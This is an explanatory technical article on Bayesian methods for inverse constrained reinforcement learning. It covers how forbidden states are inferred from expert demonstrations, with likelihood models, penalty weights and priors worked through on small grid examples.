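# Bayesian posteriors over constraints in inverse constrained reinforcement learning

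## Inferring what is forbidden from demonstrations

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) is the branch of machine learning that uses records of an expert's behaviour to infer which rules the expert obeyed. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can. Constrained reinforcement learning adds rules that the program must respect while earning that reward, but in many settings nobody can write those rules down. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of human drivers, who keep to an implicit speed limit and a minimum gap to other cars, both of which shift with traffic, weather and social norms. An engineer who wants an automated car to behave the same way can record careful drivers and try to infer the limits from the recordings.

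Most early ICRL methods return the single constraint that best fits the demonstrations. Bayesian methods return a probability distribution over constraints, so a user can see how strongly the demonstrations support each one.

### States, rewards and costs

The standard model is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function $r(s,a)$, and transition probabilities $p(s' \mid s,a)$, also called the dynamics, which give the chance of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy from a starting state produces a trajectory, $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots)$. A demonstration is a trajectory that the expert produced.

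A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost function $c(s,a)$, never negative, and a limit $\epsilon$ on the total. The learner then has to solve

$$\max_\pi \ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le \epsilon ,$$

where $T$ is the number of steps, the discount factor $\gamma$ (at most 1) makes later rewards and costs count for less, and the expectation averages over chance in both the policy and the environment.

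If $\epsilon = 0$, the constraint is hard, and a policy satisfies it only by never incurring any cost. The size of the costs no longer matters, so the constraint reduces to a set of forbidden state-action pairs. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) defines its problem this way. If $\epsilon > 0$, the constraint is soft. For example, if entering a certain cell costs 1, $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and there is no discounting, a policy that enters the cell once in every ten runs stays within the limit.

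One visit by a rule-abiding expert proves that a state is allowed if the constraint is hard, but proves much less if it is soft, because the expert may have been using part of a cost budget. The distinction is less sharp in practice. Anwar and colleagues assume hard constraints but train with a small positive limit, because their neural network outputs values strictly between 0 and 1. Every state-action pair therefore has some cost, and no policy could meet a limit of exactly zero.

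A constraint can be a legal prohibition or a physical limit. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) imagine a generic model of a car with speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². The law on a particular road may forbid speeds above 100 km/h, while a particular engine cannot produce more than 4 m/s². The speed limit is a constraint on states and the engine limit is a constraint on actions. An observer who sees only the car's behaviour cannot tell whether a constraint is legal or mechanical.

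### The inverse problem

Constrained reinforcement learning finds a good policy given a known cost function, while the inverse problem is to infer the cost function from demonstrations. Anwar and colleagues illustrate the inverse problem with two bridges. In the simulator, the lower bridge is the quicker way to the goal, but in the real world a lion sits on it, so the expert takes the upper one. A learner that knows the reward can infer from the expert's willingness to give some of it up that something must be wrong with the lower bridge.

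That inference requires a known reward, which most ICRL methods assume. Otherwise, many combinations of reward and constraint would explain the same behaviour. The dynamics are usually available too, though in different forms. Scobee and Sastry's method needs explicit transition probabilities, while Anwar and colleagues' method needs only a simulator in which the learner can practise.

A constraint and a large negative reward can keep a learner out of the same states, but they can lead to different behavior when the task changes. The following numbers illustrate an example from *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024). A short route through some state earns 10, a longer route around it earns 9, and the expert always takes the longer one. Forbidding the state explains this choice, and so does a penalty of 1.25 for entering it. If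 the longer route's reward drops to 8.5, the learner with the penalty switches to the short route, which still nets 8.75, while the learner with the constraint continues to avoid the state.

Even with the reward and the dynamics known, the demonstrations rarely single out one constraint. Consider a grid of nine cells:

```
a   b   c
•   •   •
S   x   G
```

The demonstrator starts at S, wants to reach G, moves one cell at a time (up, down, left or right) and loses a point per step. The direct route through x takes two steps, but the demonstrator takes four, along the dotted cells. If the constraint is hard and the demonstrator always picks the shortest permitted route, then x must be forbidden and the five cells on the path must be allowed. We can't tell whether a, b or c is forbidden, because a route through the top row takes six steps and this demonstrator would have ignored it either way.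 Each of the three cells can be forbidden or allowed, so there are eight possible constraints, and all eight explain the path perfectly.

Liu, Xu and colleagues illustrate the same point with a drawing of three different forbidden regions around one path, and call the problem ill-posed. A method that returns a single constraint therefore needs some way to choose among the candidates. Scobee and Sastry show that if any set of state-action pairs may serve as the constraint, the best-fitting one always forbids everything absent from the demonstrations. Their demonstrator is noisy and sometimes takes worse routes, so each extra prohibition removes alternative routes and makes the observed one more probable. To avoid this, they add small constraints one at a time and stop when the fit barely improves. Anwar and colleagues train a neural network to classify state-action pairs as allowed or forbidden,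 with an added term that favours "allowed". On the nine-cell grid, forbidding everything unseen gives {a, b, c, x}, and a preference for small constraints gives {x}. Either way, the result includes no information about the other seven candidate constraints.

The loss shows up in experiments. In 2019 Scobee and Sastry ran their algorithm on a 9-by-9 grid with 100 simulated demonstrations. It selected only true constraints but missed a forbidden action, a diagonal move up and to the left. The goal lay to the right, so the demonstrators would rarely have made that move even if it had been allowed. The output does not distinguish this action from one that the demonstrations had shown to be safe. In the same paper, they applied the method to recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The method found the obstacle but missed some of its cells and wrongly marked three free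 cells as forbidden.

### Bayes' rule for constraints

A Bayesian method keeps all the candidates and weighs them. For a constraint $C$ and demonstrations $\mathcal{D}$, Bayes' rule reads

$$p(C \mid \mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(\mathcal{D} \mid C)\, p(C)}{p(\mathcal{D})} .$$

The left-hand side is the posterior. The demonstrator likelihood $p(\mathcal{D} \mid C)$ is the probability that a model of the expert assigns to the observed behaviour if $C$ holds. The prior $p(C)$ is the probability of $C$ before the demonstrations are observed. The denominator $p(\mathcal{D})$ sums the likelihood times the prior over all candidate constraints, so that the posterior sums to 1.

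One can compute the posterior for the nine-cell grid by hand. There are $2^9 = 512$ possible sets of forbidden cells. The path rules out every set containing a visited cell, which leaves 16, and the detour rules out the eight of those in which x is allowed. If all 512 sets were equally probable at the start, each of the remaining eight has posterior probability 1/8. An 81-cell grid has about $2.4 \times 10^{24}$ sets, too many to enumerate, so practical methods for larger problems approximate the posterior by sampling or by fitting a simpler distribution to it.

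Scobee and Sastry assumed a uniform prior, which makes the posterior proportional to the likelihood, and kept only the maximum. Papadimitriou, Brown and Anwar proposed inferring the whole distribution with a sampling algorithm named BICRL, first in a workshop poster, *Bayesian Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, and then in *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown, 2022). Scobee and Sastry mention a 2018 method for computing the posterior probability that an agent is trying to satisfy a given logical specification, and the survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues lists a 2019 Bayesian method by Park and others, so Papadimitriou and colleagues go a little too far in describing earlier work as learning only single estimates. Still, BICRL is the usual starting point for the later literature. Papadimitriou and colleagues also list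 practical advantages, including that BICRL can learn from fragments of trajectories and from suboptimal demonstrations.

### Three objects called a posterior over constraints

Papers use the phrase "posterior over constraints" for mathematical objects that answer different questions.

BICRL infers a distribution over sets of forbidden states. Each sample from the posterior gives every state an indicator, 1 if the state is forbidden and 0 if it is allowed. The sample also includes a penalty weight, which is the reward the modelled demonstrator loses for a violation. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (2024) keeps this structure but attaches the indicators and penalty weights to features of the environment, and learns from an expert's preferences between demonstrations.

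Other work puts the distribution over cost functions, usually through their parameters. Each sample is a complete function that assigns a cost to every state, including states that don't appear in the demonstrations. To estimate the probability that a state is forbidden, one draws many functions and counts how often the state violates the limit. Liu, Xu and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Xu and Liu that samples functions by randomly switching off parts of a neural network. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) uses a Gaussian process, a distribution defined directly on functions, and samples candidate constraint functions from it to decide which start and goal points to request for the next demonstration.

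The third object is a separate distribution over feasibility at each state-action pair. Feasibility, written $\phi$, ranges from 0 (not allowed) to 1 (fully allowed). In the benchmark paper, Liu and colleagues train a network that outputs, for every pair, the two parameters of a Beta distribution (a flexible family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1), and they set the cost to $1-\phi$. The two parameters represent uncertainty about feasibility as well as its mean. For example, Beta(1, 1) and Beta(50, 50) both have mean 0.5. Beta(1, 1) is flat, which represents ignorance about how far the action is allowed. Beta(50, 50) has about 95% of its mass between 0.4 and 0.6, which represents confidence that the action is allowed about halfway.

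A value of 0.5 is harder to interpret. Under a hard constraint, a pair is either forbidden or not, but a Beta distribution gives zero probability to exactly 0 and exactly 1, so one has to read $\phi$ itself as a probability of safety or pick a threshold. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) places a Beta distribution on whole trajectories and interprets the value as the share of people who would judge the trajectory safe. Under this interpretation, 0.5 means that people disagree, and it need not move towards 0 or 1 however many demonstrations are added. Readers therefore have to check which quantity a reported "probability 0.5" describes.

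### Reading a posterior

Nobody can inspect $10^{24}$ probabilities, so methods output summaries. The maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate is the candidate constraint with the highest posterior probability. The posterior mean averages over all candidates, weighted by their posterior probabilities. When each candidate is a set of forbidden states, the posterior mean of a state's indicator equals the marginal probability that the state is forbidden, which is the total probability of all the sets that contain it.

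These summaries can leave very different impressions. If each of the nine cells instead has an independent prior probability of 0.1 of being forbidden, the most probable constraint is {x}, with posterior probability $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$. This constraint alone suggests that the whole top row is open, but the posterior gives a 27% chance that at least one cell in that row is forbidden. The marginals reflect this uncertainty, with a 0.1 probability of being forbidden for each of a, b and c.

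Marginals also omit the dependence between states. Suppose a demonstrator avoids a short walled corridor made of two cells and takes the only other route. At least one of the two cells must be forbidden, but the path does not reveal which. With a uniform prior, the three possibilities (one cell, the other, or both) each have posterior probability 1/3, so each cell has a marginal probability of 2/3 of being forbidden. A planner that treated the cells as independent would give the corridor a 1/9 chance of being open, although the true posterior probability is zero.

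Many methods compute a distribution but use only point estimates from it. The 2024 preference-based method returns only MAP values. According to *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, earlier methods, including the one in the 2022 benchmark paper, used only the expected feasibility. The paper's own method, also from 2024, uses a low quantile instead. At a confidence level of 90%, it uses the value that the true feasibility exceeds with probability 0.9, so a wide distribution leads to a stricter constraint than a narrow one with the same mean.

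Such caution is only as good as the distribution it relies on, and that distribution is weakest for states that appear in no demonstration. On the nine-cell grid, the posterior probability that cell b is forbidden is 0.5 with the uniform prior and 0.1 with the other prior. Both values are the same as the prior probabilities, because the demonstration provided no information about cell b.

Researchers disagree on how to treat such states. The benchmark paper considers it reasonable to infer that places no expert visited must be unsafe, but for b that would be a guess. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (2021), which extends Scobee and Sastry's approach to environments with random transitions, reports this kind of failure on a simulated grid with 100 demonstrations. The algorithm wrongly added a state on the edge of the demonstrated area as its sixth constraint,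 while missing true constraints outside that area. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) treats the safety of undemonstrated states as uncertain and trains the learner to value actions there less, in expectation, than actions the experts took.

In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (October 2026) still list the scarcity of guarantees on how accurately ICRL recovers constraints as a weakness of the field. Their method generates artificial trajectories that are close to the demonstrations but would have earned more reward, and treats them as evidence of what is forbidden. On the nine-cell grid, this reasoning provides evidence that x is forbidden, because the demonstrator gave up reward to avoid it, but provides none about a, b and c. A Bayesian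 method still assigns a probability to each of those three cells, but how useful that probability is to someone deciding whether to enter one is an open question.

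## How a demonstration counts as evidence about constraints

On the nine-cell grid, the demonstrator always took the shortest permitted route, so each candidate constraint either explained the path perfectly or contradicted it. Real experts hesitate, misjudge distances and sometimes take a worse route for no visible reason, so a usable likelihood has to give inferior routes some probability. *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that when inferring rewards, the true form of the likelihood is unknown and the usual formula is an approximation. The same is true for constraints, and different approximations can give very different odds from the same demonstrations.

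### Maximum entropy over trajectories

Scobee and Sastry and Anwar and colleagues both start from the maximum-entropy model. In an environment without randomness, a demonstrator that obeys constraint $C$ produces trajectory $\tau$ with probability

$$p(\tau \mid C) = \frac{e^{\beta r(\tau)}}{Z(C)} \ \text{ if } \tau \text{ is allowed, and } 0 \text{ otherwise}, \qquad Z(C) = \sum_{\tau' \text{ allowed under } C} e^{\beta r(\tau')} ,$$

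where $r(\tau)$ is the total reward of the trajectory. The partition function $Z(C)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The rationality parameter $\beta$ sets how strongly the demonstrator prefers higher reward. At $\beta = 0$ it picks among the allowed trajectories at random, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches a perfect optimiser. Among all distributions with the same average reward, this one has the most entropy, so it assumes as little as possible beyond that average.

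In an example with four cells labelled A to D (cell C is not the constraint $C$ in the formulas), a demonstrator can reach its goal by three routes, one through each of A, B and C. The routes have weights $e^{\beta r(\tau)}$ of 6, 3 and 1, so if nothing is forbidden, the demonstrator takes them with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If A is forbidden, $Z$ falls from 10 to 4, and the probability of the route through B rises from 0.3 to 0.75.

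The demonstrator takes B five times. Suppose each cell was forbidden with prior probability 0.5, independently of the others. B must be allowed, because the demonstrator entered it. No route passes D, so its probability stays at 0.5 whatever the demonstrator does. That leaves four possibilities for A and C:

| Forbidden | Probability of taking B once | Probability of taking B five times | Posterior |
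|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.30 | 0.0024 | 0.002 |
| C only | 0.33 | 0.0041 | 0.003 |
| A only | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| A and C | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |

Adding up the rows gives a posterior probability of about 0.99 that A is forbidden and 0.81 that C is.

### Attractive and unattractive cells

The difference between A and C follows from a short derivation. Let $X$ be a set of cells that the demonstrations avoid, and let $m$ be the probability that a demonstrator obeying $C$ alone would enter $X$ at some point. The trajectories that enter $X$ make up a share $m$ of $Z(C)$. Forbidding $X$ as well removes them, so $Z(C \cup X) = (1-m)\,Z(C)$. The rewards of the observed trajectories stay the same. For $N$ independent demonstrations,

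$$\frac{p(\mathcal{D} \mid C \cup X)}{p(\mathcal{D} \mid C)} = \left(\frac{Z(C)}{Z(C \cup X)}\right)^{N} = (1-m)^{-N} .$$

If cell C is allowed, forbidding cell A removes 60% of the probability, so five demonstrations favour forbidding A by $0.4^{-5}$, or about 98 to 1. If A is allowed, forbidding C removes only 10%, and the same demonstrations favour forbidding C by about 1.7 to 1. The demonstrator never entered either cell, but avoiding A is stronger evidence of a constraint because it meant giving up a good route, while the demonstrator would rarely have used C anyway.

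*Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2023) also distinguishes states that experts avoid because of a constraint from states they skip because the reward there is low. Under the formula, reaching odds of 20 to 1 that a cell is constrained takes 4 demonstrations that avoid it if $m = 0.6$, 29 if $m = 0.1$ and 299 if $m = 0.01$. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm missed the forbidden diagonal move because it led away from the goal, so demonstrators would rarely have made it even if it had been allowed.

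The factor $(1-m)^{-N}$ is never below 1, so staying out of a cell is never evidence that the cell is allowed. With hard constraints and independent priors, the probability that a cell is constrained falls below its prior only if a demonstration visits the cell, and then it falls to zero.

The share $m$ also depends on what else is forbidden. If A is forbidden, cell C's share of the remaining probability rises from 0.1 to 0.25, and the evidence that C is forbidden strengthens from 1.7:1 to 4.2:1. Most of the 0.81 probability that C is forbidden comes from this case. If A were known to be allowed, that probability would be only 0.63. Forbidding one cell can also reduce another's share. In a two-cell corridor, forbidding one cell closes the corridor, so forbidding the other removes no further probability.

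A larger grid has too many routes to list, so $m$ has to be calculated another way. The standard maximum-entropy algorithm calculates the expected number of visits to each state, which counts a trajectory twice if it returns to the same state. Scobee and Sastry changed the calculation to track whether each trajectory has visited the state yet, which gives $m$ directly.

In Scobee and Sastry's 2019 grid simulations, more demonstrations reduced the share of false constraints. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold for adding constraints, the algorithm could match the observed behaviour closely and still forbid many cells that were allowed. A cell with a moderate $m$ can easily go unvisited by chance in a handful of runs, and forbidding it always improves the fit. Scobee and Sastry decided not to use the likelihood to determine when to stop adding constraints, because it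 depends on the number of demonstrations. This dependence is useful for a Bayesian method, since a hundred drivers avoiding a road should be stronger evidence of a constraint than two drivers avoiding it.

### When the environment is random

The trajectory formula gives the wrong probabilities when the outcome of an action is uncertain. Suppose a demonstrator with $\beta = 1$ chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a gamble that pays 4 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise. The obvious extension of the formula multiplies each trajectory's weight by the chance of its random transitions. A winning gamble then has weight $0.1\,e^{4} \approx 5.5$, a losing gamble 0.9 and the safe action $e^{1} \approx 2.7$. Under this model, the demonstrator gambles 70% of the time and wins 86% of those gambles, as if it could influence the outcome, although the true chance of winning is 10%.

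Scobee and Sastry accept the trajectory formula as an approximation where random outcomes have little effect on behaviour. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* replaces it with maximum causal entropy, which makes each action depend only on what has happened so far. For an allowed action,

$$\pi_C(a \mid s) = e^{\beta\,[Q_C(s,a) - V_C(s)]}, \qquad Q_C(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[V_C(s')\big],$$

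$$V_C(s) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \sum_{a \text{ allowed in } s} e^{\beta Q_C(s,a)} .$$

$Q_C(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $V_C(s)$ is the value of being in $s$. The computation works backwards from the final step. If nothing is random, it gives the same probabilities as the trajectory formula. (Baert and colleagues use the letter $\beta$ for the reciprocal of the quantity meant here, so a larger $\beta$ in their paper means a more random demonstrator.)

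In the causal model, the gamble is worth its average of 0.4, and the demonstrator takes it only 35% of the time. If the demonstrator plays safe five times in a row, the causal model gives odds of about 9 to 1 that gambling is forbidden, while the trajectory formula gives about 415 to 1. Applying the trajectory formula to a demonstrator that follows the causal model would therefore treat ordinary caution as near-certain evidence of a constraint.

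The causal counterpart of $1-m$ is the ratio $F = e^{\beta\,[V_{C \cup X}(s_0) - V_C(s_0)]}$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. Each demonstration that avoids $X$ contributes a factor of $1/F$ on average, on a log scale, though the exact factor also depends on which random transitions occurred.

Randomness also makes it less clear what obeying a constraint means, since a gust of wind can push a careful demonstrator into a forbidden cell. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* allows an action if its chance of landing in a forbidden state is below some threshold. The 2021 paper's experiments used a threshold of 25% on a grid where moves went astray 10% of the time. In an appendix, Scobee and Sastry suggest instead assuming that someone discarded the runs with violations, and adjusting the transition probabilities to account for this. Which treatment is right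 depends on how the demonstrations were collected, which may not be clear from the demonstrations themselves.

### Choosing actions by their Q-values

A third model comes from Bayesian work on inferring rewards. As *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) recounts, Ramachandran and Amir proposed in 2007 that a demonstrator picks each action with probability

$$p(a \mid s, C) = \frac{e^{\beta Q^*_C(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^*_C(s,a')}} ,$$

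where $Q^*_C(s,a)$ is the total reward from taking $a$ and then acting optimally under $C$. This is a softmax, a function that turns values into probabilities while favouring the larger ones. The demonstrator may err now, but it plans as if it will never err again.

The Q-value softmax formula looks almost the same as the causal-entropy one, but the two can give very different probabilities. Suppose a demonstrator stands at a fork. A corridor on the left has one route to the goal, a door on the right opens into a room with ten, and all eleven routes are equally good. Under the entropy models, each route is equally probable, so the demonstrator goes right with probability 10/11. Under the Q-value softmax, both directions have the same value, so the probability is 1/2. If the demonstrator goes left five times, the entropy models give odds of about 161,000 to 1 that the door is forbidden, while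 the softmax gives 32 to 1.

The softmax seems closer to how a person would choose at such a fork. The entropy models also depend awkwardly on how finely the engineer divides the space, because splitting one path into ten nearly identical ones makes that side more probable. But they allow for a demonstrator that will keep making mistakes later, which matters if one side is full of hazards.

A likelihood for single actions can use fragments of a recording, a practical advantage over one for whole trajectories. This lets BICRL, the method of Papadimitriou and colleagues, infer constraints from separate state-action pairs. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes BICRL with the causal-entropy values in place of $Q^*$.

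### Violations and finite penalties

Under a hard constraint, any demonstration that breaks the rule has probability zero. If the demonstrator in the three-route example goes through A just once, the probability that A is forbidden falls from 0.99 to 0, and no later demonstration can raise it. A small recording error can have this effect. Scobee and Sastry mapped their volunteers' paths onto squares one foot wide, so a position recorded a few inches off could have permanently ruled out a constraint on a square of the obstacle. They state that their method learns a constraint only if every demonstration respects it.

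The usual remedy is a finite penalty weight, written $w$, which changes the modelled reward to

$$r_C(s,a) = r(s,a) - w\, z_s ,$$

where $z_s$ is the forbidden-state indicator. Any of the three models above can then supply the likelihood. The preference-based method in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* also uses this form of reward. In its 2024 simulation of a point moving around two obstacles, entering one cost 10 and entering the other cost 100. Anyone working from the survey should be careful here. Its formula for BICRL multiplies the penalty by the logarithm of an indicator that is 0 for a violation. That logarithm is minus infinity, which makes the constraint hard again whatever the penalty.

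Suppose a violation in the three-route example divides a route's weight by 100, which corresponds to $\beta w \approx 4.6$. If A is forbidden and cell C allowed, the weights are 0.06, 3 and 1. Five trips through B now favour the prohibition on A by 91 to 1, slightly less than the 98 to 1 under a hard constraint. One further trip through A cuts the odds to 2.2 to 1, but more trips through B can raise the odds again.

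The result is sensitive to $w$. If a violation divides the weight by 10,000, the same six trips give odds of 41 to 1 that A is allowed. If a violation only halves the weight, the five trips through B give odds of just 6 to 1 that A is forbidden, and the trip through A lowers those odds only slightly. BICRL therefore infers the penalty weight together with the indicators. The posterior then divides its probability between two explanations for a stray visit to A: either A is allowed, or the demonstrator doesn't mind the penalty much.

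Other methods contain a penalty under another name. The network of Anwar and colleagues multiplies a trajectory's weight by a number between 0 and 1 for each state-action pair, which plays the role of $e^{-\beta w}$. Liu and colleagues show that a soft constraint, which limits expected cost, is also equivalent to a penalty, namely a multiple of the cost subtracted from the reward. In the example, a demonstrator that may go through A in at most one run in ten behaves as if $\beta w$ were about 2.6, even though its occasional trips through A break no rule.

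### Repeated habits

The exponent $N$ in $(1-m)^{-N}$ counts independent demonstrations. Five recordings of one commuter may not be independent, because she may have chosen her route years ago and never reconsidered it. If the five trips through B reflect a single decision, the right exponent is 1. The posterior probability that A is forbidden then drops from 0.99 to 0.73, and the probability for C drops from 0.81 to 0.56. The user could not detect this from the likelihood, because five identical trips are exactly what the model predicts if both A and C are forbidden.

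The same problem can arise within one recording. Suppose a driver passes ten exits that lead to a shortcut, and the model gives a 30% chance of taking each exit if the shortcut is allowed. Passing all ten then favors the shortcut being forbidden by $0.7^{-10}$, or about 35 to 1. But if the driver made a single decision before setting off, with a 30% chance of choosing the shortcut, the evidence is only about 1.4 to 1. Methods that accept separate state-action pairs are especially prone to this error, because they count ten pairs from one trip the same as ten pairs from ten different drivers.

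A simple correction is to raise the likelihood to a power below 1 that reflects how many independent decisions the recordings contain. The analyst still has to estimate the number of independent decisions from how the data were collected.

### Safety margins

A demonstrator may also avoid cells that no rule forbids. A driver who stays at 90 km/h under a limit of 100 loses time on every trip, and under each model above this counts as evidence that 95 is forbidden. In the three-route example, suppose A is allowed but lies beside a cliff, and the demonstrator prefers to stay away from the edge. The posterior probability that A is forbidden is still 0.99. More demonstrations make the error worse, because the demonstrator keeps avoiding A and the probability approaches 1.

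Random transitions in the environment can cause part of such a margin, and a model that includes them can account for it. On the 2021 grid described above, a move that goes astray ends up in one of seven other directions, so a step alongside a forbidden cell has about a 1.4% chance of landing in it. A threshold of 25% allows that step, but a threshold of 1% rules it out and produces a margin one cell wide. A finite penalty has a similar effect. If the penalty for landing in the forbidden cell is 100, each step beside it carries an average penalty of 1.4, and a demonstrator may well prefer a longer route. In these models, the forbidden cell explains why the demonstrator avoids its neighbours, so there is less reason to think the neighbours are forbidden too.

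This helps only if the assumed tolerance is roughly right. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* estimates it by choosing the strictest threshold that no demonstration breaks, which tends to overstate how strict the rule was. The paper also notes that people may judge risk differently from its model. Adopting the expert's extra caution may do no harm in a robot that will copy the expert, but a posterior meant to locate the actual rule will put high probability on the wrong one.

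### An unknown β

All the numbers so far assume that $\beta$ is known. Halving it in the three-route example replaces the weights with their square roots, about 2.4, 1.7 and 1. A demonstrator that cares less about reward is less strongly drawn to A, so avoiding A is less surprising. With cell C allowed, the odds against A fall from 98 to 1 to about 25 to 1. For cell C, however, the evidence gets stronger:

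| β relative to the original | Evidence against A, with C allowed | Posterior that A is forbidden | Posterior that C is forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 to 1 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 25 to 1 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 98 to 1 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 2,060 to 1 | above 0.99 | 0.63 |
| no limit | no limit | 1 | 0.50 |

Suppose route C is worse than route B, which is open, and the demonstrations never use C. A careless demonstrator would probably take C occasionally, so its absence is evidence that C is forbidden. A perfect optimiser would never take C while B is open, so the absence is no evidence of a constraint. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) describes this limit of perfect optimisation for rewards, where each choice implies that no other available option had a higher reward. For constraints, each choice implies that every route better than the chosen one is closed, but gives no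 evidence about whether worse routes are closed.

In the nine-cell grid, the demonstration was uninformative about the top row only because the demonstrator was perfect. With $\beta = 1$ and a loss of one point per step, a demonstrator that never revisits a cell would pass through b about 29% of the time if only x were forbidden, so avoiding b would be weak evidence that b is forbidden.

A wrong $\beta$ can therefore make the posterior overconfident about some cells and underconfident about others. The Bayesian approach is to give $\beta$ a prior and average over it. If the $\beta$ values in the three middle rows of the table are equally probable beforehand, the posterior probability of being forbidden is 0.99 for A and 0.76 for C. The five trips barely help to identify $\beta$, because when A and C are both forbidden, B is the only route left and a careless demonstrator takes it as reliably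 as a careful one. The probabilities of the three values move only from 0.33 each to 0.28, 0.31 and 0.40.

In the likelihood, $\beta$ only multiplies the reward, so Scobee and Sastry drop $\beta$ from their formulas and assume that the reward function already includes it. For their walking experiment, they estimated this scaled reward from recordings of people crossing the same floor before the obstacle was there. With no obstacle to avoid, any deviation from the shortest path reflected how the volunteers normally walk. This is a good way to estimate $\beta$ where such recordings exist, provided that people walk with the same precision when they have an obstacle to avoid.

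## How the prior settles beliefs about undemonstrated states

In the three-route example, each cell started with a 0.5 probability of being forbidden, and nothing in the demonstrations justified that number. Suppose instead that forbidden cells are rarer and each has a prior probability of 0.1, still independently of the others. The demonstrator again takes route B five times. The likelihoods stay the same, but the prior now favours possibilities with fewer forbidden cells:

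| Forbidden | Prior | Probability of taking B five times | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither A nor C | 0.81 | 0.0024 | 0.06 |
| C only | 0.09 | 0.0041 | 0.01 |
| A only | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| A and C | 0.01 | 1 | 0.30 |

The posterior probability of being forbidden falls only from 0.99 to 0.93 for A, but from 0.81 to 0.31 for C. D lies on no route, so its posterior probability is now 0.1, the same as its prior.

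### Strong evidence, weak evidence and none

The three cells differ in $m$, the probability that the demonstrator would have entered the cell if it were allowed. If the status of the other cells is held fixed, a cell's prior odds of being forbidden are multiplied by $(1-m)^{-N}$ after $N$ demonstrations that avoid it. Lowering the prior probability from 0.5 to 0.1 divides the odds by nine.

A reward-seeker would have used A most of the time, so avoiding it five times gives odds of about 98 to 1 for a prohibition. These odds still clearly favor a prohibition after being divided by nine. The same demonstrator would seldom have used C, so avoiding it gives odds of only between 1.7 to 1 and 4.2 to 1, and the prior determines whether the posterior is above or below 0.5. For D, $m$ is zero, so there is no evidence.

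C's probability rises with more data, to 0.66 after ten trips through B and 0.97 after twenty, while D's stays at 0.1.

The same cell can move from one group to another when the task changes. If the best route in a second task went through D, with $m = 0.6$, five demonstrations that avoided D would raise the probability that D is constrained from 0.1 to 0.92, and a single visit would lower it to zero. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* uses this effect to choose new tasks. For each constraint function sampled from its posterior, the method looks for a point on the sampled boundary where the posterior is most uncertain. It then picks a start and a goal for which the best permitted route should touch the boundary at that point, and asks the demonstrator for that route.

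Strong evidence about a group of states can be weak evidence about each member. Suppose a perfect demonstrator avoids a corridor of ten cells that would have been its shortest route. At least one cell must be forbidden. With a prior of 0.1 per cell, each cell's probability rises only to $0.1/(1-0.9^{10})$, or about 0.15. With a prior of 0.5, it rises to 0.5005.

### Why the posterior equals the prior

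Let $z_s$ be the forbidden-state indicator of state $s$, and let $z_{-s}$ stand for the indicators of all the other states. Call $s$ irrelevant if its status never affects the likelihood, whatever the status of the other states:

$$p(\mathcal{D} \mid z_s = 1, z_{-s}) = p(\mathcal{D} \mid z_s = 0, z_{-s}) \quad \text{for every } z_{-s} .$$

Both sides can then be written $p(\mathcal{D} \mid z_{-s})$. If the prior is independent, $p(z_s, z_{-s}) = p(z_s)\,p(z_{-s})$, and Bayes' rule gives

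$$p(z_s \mid \mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(z_s) \sum_{z_{-s}} p(\mathcal{D} \mid z_{-s})\, p(z_{-s})}{p(\mathcal{D})} = p(z_s),$$

because the sum in the numerator is $p(\mathcal{D})$ itself. The number of demonstrations appears nowhere in the argument, so a million of them leave $s$ exactly where one does. The proof also covers an unknown $\beta$ or penalty weight, provided that the prior makes them independent of $z_s$.

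Demonstrations give no evidence about whether a state is constrained if the demonstrator cannot reach it within the time allowed, or if the demonstrator is a perfect optimiser and every route through the state is worse than one known to be open. A noisy demonstrator has a tiny chance of visiting almost any state, so its demonstrations give slight evidence about many of these states, but too little to make much difference in practice. If the probability $m$ that a demonstration would visit an unconstrained state is one in a million, a thousand demonstrations that avoid the state multiply the odds that it is constrained by 1.001. Moving from even odds to 20 to 1 would take about three million such demonstrations.

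Without independence, the same steps give

$$p(z_s \mid \mathcal{D}) = \sum_{z_{-s}} p(z_s \mid z_{-s})\; p(z_{-s} \mid \mathcal{D}) .$$

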